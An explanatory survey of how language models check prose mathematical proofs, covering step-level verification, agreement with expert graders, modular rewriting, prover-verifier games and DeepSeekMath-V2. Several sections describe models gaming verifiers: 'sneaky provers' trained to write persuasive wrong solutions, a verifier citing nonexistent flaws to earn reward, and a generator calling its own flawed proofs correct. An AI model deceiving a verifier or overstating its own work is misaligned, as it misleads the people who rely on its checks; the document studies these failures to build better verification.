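Under the strict standard, a step that follows from sound premises can't be the source of an error, so looking ahead helps only because judges miss errors. The test also compares neighbouring lines, which may be unrelated. In a proof with two branches, the last line of one branch comes just before the first line of the other but gives it no support. If each line cited the earlier lines it relies on, a program could instead compare each line with the later lines that use it.

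## Checking mathematical proofs written in prose

Mathematicians rarely write out and justify every step of a proof. One sentence may skip a page of calculation or rely on a theorem that took another paper to prove. Language models now write proofs in this style for olympiad and research problems. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one false assertion can make a whole proof fail even when the rest of the argument is locally valid.

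### What counts as a step

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, cuts a proof into pieces that each add at most one new mathematical statement. The usual proof that √2 is irrational assumes that √2 = a/b in lowest terms and shows that a² is even. The next step concludes that a is even too. Sun sorts everything this step needs into three sets:

| Set | Contents | In this step |
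|---|---|---|
| Local context, Γ | Statements from the proof itself, including unspoken ones | a² is even; a is an integer |
| External knowledge, Σ | Non-trivial results from elsewhere | An integer with an even square is even |
| Background theory, T | Routine logic and algebra | Nothing beyond applying the rule |

A step is valid if its conclusion follows from the statements it relies on and all of those statements hold at that point in the proof. For example, an assumption made for one case no longer holds after that case ends.

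Atomicity is difficult to require because the border between Σ and T depends on the reader. A beginner may want a proof that an integer with an even square is even, while a number theorist will hardly notice when a step uses this fact. Sun doesn't ask for steps down to the axioms, because the text would become enormous and the model would check it less well. The rubric of *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, accepts an implicit step if a specialist would find it trivial. Research papers may not divide into steps at all. For its collection of faulty papers, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) records only which lemma or theorem contains the error.

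### Writing out a step before judging it

Sun's method asks a model to expand each step in detail, on the theory that a step the model can't expand probably has a gap. The model is GPT-5.4, running as an agent that can search the web:

1. It splits the proof, copies every mathematical sentence word for word into a file for some step, and marks all the steps as open.
2. For each step, it writes down the assertion, the three sets and a detailed derivation. For every outside result, it has to state the exact version used, give a proof or a precise source, and explain why the result applies.
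3. It marks the step as verified only if all of this succeeds, and it may not substitute an argument of its own.
4. It marks a step as flawed only if it can name a false statement or an invalid inference. It then re-examines the objection and reopens the step if the objection doesn't hold up.
5. It splits any step that turns out to be too coarse.

The proof passes when every step is verified. It fails if the agent confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five consecutive rounds.

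One flawed proof shows why the outside results need their own list. In it, a space X covers another space Y twice, so that two points of X lie over each point of Y. The proof cites a rule that the compactly supported Euler characteristic, χc, doubles in such cases, and concludes that χc(X) = 2χc(Y). The conclusion follows from the rule, but the rule is false for infinite spaces like these. Someone who has to find a source for the rule is more likely to notice the error than a reader who only follows the argument.

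Sun tested the method on 21 solutions to problems from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute questions from their own research. Eleven solutions were valid and ten were flawed. Nine of the valid ones came from an agent called Aletheia and two from OpenAI. To get credit for a flawed proof, a verifier also had to identify a faulty step. These are averages over three runs:

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
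|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Agent, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Agent, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Agent, Sun's method | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Sun's method was the only one that never accepted a flawed proof, but it judged no more proofs correctly overall than plain sentence-by-sentence reading did. The test included only ten flawed proofs, and a verifier that accepts a quarter of all flawed proofs would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time. When Sun ran the agent ten more times on a shortened version of one flawed proof, it accepted the error once. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly with a single prompt asking it to find flaws or gaps, though Sun suspects that its training included material about these problems.

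The three valid proofs that the agent rejected relied on unstated conventions. Two of them, for the same problem, needed the diagonal entries of a matrix to be positive. Experts in the field assume this, but the stated definition also allows zeros. The third assumed that certain groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them. When Sun supplied this assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, the agent accepted the proof. A writer can prevent such rejections by listing the field's conventions at the start.

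### How closely models agree with expert graders

Several benchmarks since 2025 compare how models and experts grade proofs. Experts find it fairly easy to say whether a proof is right or wrong. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), they marked fewer than 3% of model-written proofs as uncertain. A finer scale leaves more room for disagreement. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), experts used the usual olympiad scale of 0 to 7 to grade model-written proofs for 145 competition problems.

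Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, used the same scale for 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They made these by inserting errors into correct solutions, which gave them control over the type and severity of each error. Two experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. To measure agreement, Ospanov and colleagues used a score that penalizes large differences more than small ones:

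```
agreement = 1 − (sum of w × O) / (sum of w × E)
w = (i − j)² / 49
```

Here O is how often the graders give grades i and j to the same proof, and E is how often they would by chance. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. The experts scored 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model scored 0.53, which is more relevant to new results because they have no reference solution.

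Models often graded proofs too high. Even with the marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.35 points too many on average and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few. Having a model argue for each possible grade and then judge those arguments raised Gemini's agreement with the experts to 0.63, compared with 0.46 for the best majority vote over 16 ordinary readings.

On another benchmark, an automatic grader's average grades agreed much more closely with those of experts. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), experts and the grader both marked 840 solutions by 14 models. Their average grades per model correlated at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. But a grader can rank models correctly and still misjudge many proofs, because grades that are too high and too low cancel out in an average. The paper recommends keeping human graders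 for individual results.

*MathNet* (2026) has a clear example of graders' errors cancelling out. Four model graders marked Claude Opus 4.5's answers to 35 problems and gave it 31%, 39%, 42% and 72%. Their mean was 46.0%, close to the experts' 46.8%, although no single grader was within four points of the experts. In one set of results for GPT-5, all four graders scored too high, and their mean was 87.1% against the experts' 76.8%.

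For false acceptances, the step labels in Hard2Verify are more informative. Pandit and colleagues had experts label 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions, and 780 of the steps were wrong. Their published scores imply these rates:

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 90% |

The strongest verifier tested, GPT-5, accepted at most 21% of the wrong steps. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

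The accepted errors included gaps that are easy to miss. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere, and in another, Claude Sonnet 4 left out one branch of a case analysis. Seed-OSS-36B, an open verifier, accepted both. Verifiers also struggle with definitions. *GTBench* (2026), which covers graph theory, reports that on one topic experts found hallucinated content, but the model judge classed the same answers as using the wrong algorithm. The researchers suspect that the judge has trouble noticing subtly wrong definitions in long proofs.

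### Grading the whole proof or its parts

One way to get a verifier to check every step is to require a verdict on each. Pandit and colleagues compared asking directly for the first wrong step with asking for a label on every step and taking the first one marked wrong. Labeling every step raised GPT-5's score for finding the first error from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6, so both methods are worth testing on the verifier being used. Longer reasoning also helped. On step labels, gpt-oss-120b's score rose from 61.5 at low effort to 74.6 at high effort, whereas a majority vote over as many as 16 quick readings hardly helped the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

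Barkallah and colleagues go further and rewrite the proof before checking it. A model divides it into modules, each with premises, a conclusion and a proof in ordinary language. Dependencies between modules may not be circular. The model then checks each module separately, seeing only its premises and the statements of any other modules it uses, which the model takes as proved. Finally, the model decides which objections are serious enough to count.

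An early result in a solution to a 2024 olympiad problem was that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma treated this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The checker detected the discrepancy when the two statements appeared together in one module.

Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with having the same model read the original proof:

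| Material | Whole proof | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify, eight runs | About 90% of wrong steps found | About the same, with 28% fewer false alarms per proof |
| 100 research papers with 109 known errors, eight runs | Roughly 40% of errors missed | Also roughly 40%, but somewhat fewer, with fewer false alarms |
| 16 First Proof solutions with 24 errors, one run | 54% of errors found | 66% of errors found |

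The difference in the last row amounts to about three errors. Some of the false alarms for the research papers may be real errors, because the known errors include only those that the papers' authors later disclosed.

Checking smaller pieces isn't enough by itself, because the checker evidently also needs to see only the right premises for each piece. On Hard2Verify, the full method also did better than judging each original step alone or with the whole solution in view. Giving the checker the whole rewritten proof also worked better than giving it the original, so some of the gain comes from the rewriting. But a rewrite can fix an error without flagging it, a risk that Guo and colleagues also had to guard against when translating students' proofs into Lean. The system therefore compares the rewrite with the original and corrects any differences it finds.

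### Training a model to be easy to check

Rewriting would be unnecessary if the generator wrote checkable proofs. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models to write checkable solutions to grade-school word problems with known answers. When they first rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

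Kirchner and colleagues then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. They assign the prover one of two roles at random. As a helpful prover, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. As a sneaky prover, it should write convincing solutions with wrong answers. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct from incorrect solutions, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
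2. The prover learns to convince this verifier while playing its role.

The reward that worked best depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

| Verifier's score | Solution fits the role | Solution doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Above average | +V′ | −V′ |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover therefore loses reward for a convincing wrong answer, and a correct solution earns nothing good unless it also convinces the verifier.

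Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they judged them as well as they judged solutions from the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. However, OpenAI reports that the prover's accuracy improved only half as much as it did from training on correct answers alone, a loss known as the legibility tax.

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution miscalculates 5 × 9 as 36. A later one does all its arithmetic correctly but multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. People also became worse at judging sneaky solutions over time, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

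Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes training one model to solve problems and another to translate its solutions into a checkable form, so the solver doesn't have to give up accuracy for readability. Barkallah and colleagues divide the work similarly. In both cases, someone has to check that the translation keeps the original argument.

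### Provers that grade their own proofs

Olympiad proofs often have no final answer to check against an answer key, so when a model is trained to write them, a verifier has to supply the reward. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and grade it 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had fatal flaws. Experts graded the first proofs used to train the verifier, and its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and theirs.

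The verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right grade and citing problems that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems existed and justified the grade. With the meta-verifier's feedback, the quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier itself assigned these quality scores, so they are weak evidence that the analyses improved.

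The generator had a similar weakness. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues made honest self-assessment part of its reward:

```
reward = 0.76 × proof's grade
       + 0.24 × (1 − |own grade − proof's grade|) × quality of self-assessment
```

If the self-assessment is otherwise perfect, the reward works out like this:

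| Proof's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a flaw earns something, but fixing it earns much more.

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each. It repeatedly revises the best proofs in response to the flaws found, and stops when one proof passes all 64 assessments or after 16 rounds. Experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. The proofs for the fully solved problems had all passed the 64 assessments. These results are much stronger evidence than a separate comparison in which DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because its own verifier graded that comparison.

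### Text that persuades the verifier

A generator trained against a verifier learns to write whatever the verifier accepts, which may include wrong proofs. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new sneaky provers against finished verifiers. These attacks took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round. After the initial round, no attack on verifiers ten times that size succeeded within the 8,000 training steps allowed. The tests covered only a few kinds of attack, so the larger verifiers may have other weaknesses.

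DeepSeekMath-V2 trains its verifier on new proofs from its generator, but does not train the generator to write wrong proofs that look convincing. In the last two rounds, models supplied all the labels. A proof was labeled correct if repeated assessments found no genuine problem in it. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments. Still, if every assessment misses an error, the flawed proof enters the training data labeled correct, and the next verifier may learn to accept the same error.

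Repeated assessments help less if they tend to miss the same mistakes. Barkallah and colleagues cite work by Dang and others on what they call a "cognitive well", where a grader misses the same basic mistake throughout a family of proofs. Their remedy is to extract individual lemmas and check them in a fresh context.

Searching through many attempted proofs makes wrong ones more common among those a verifier accepts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts are right, and the verifier accepts all 10 but also 5% of the wrong ones. It will accept about 50 wrong proofs, so only one in six accepted proofs will be right. A final check by someone whose verdict wasn't used in the training or the search is therefore especially valuable.

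### Machine-checked proofs and readable ones

Lean's checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how persuasively it is written. Barkallah and colleagues give two reasons why Lean proofs are easy to check: every step has exactly one meaning, and the proof consists of units with stated premises and conclusions. A prose proof can be written in similar units, but its words remain open to interpretation.

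In 2025, Pandit and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as their example of a problem whose solution would be hard to verify. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof that was found with the company's model Claude and ran to 17 million lines of Lean. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version posted on November 25.

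At 50 lines a page, the original would fill 340,000 pages and the shorter version about 1,500. Nobody has to read either to trust the result, as long as the formal statement and its definitions match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who wants to know why the hypothesis is true needs an explanation in prose. The Lean check doesn't cover that explanation, so a reader still has to compare its steps with the formal proof or check them separately.
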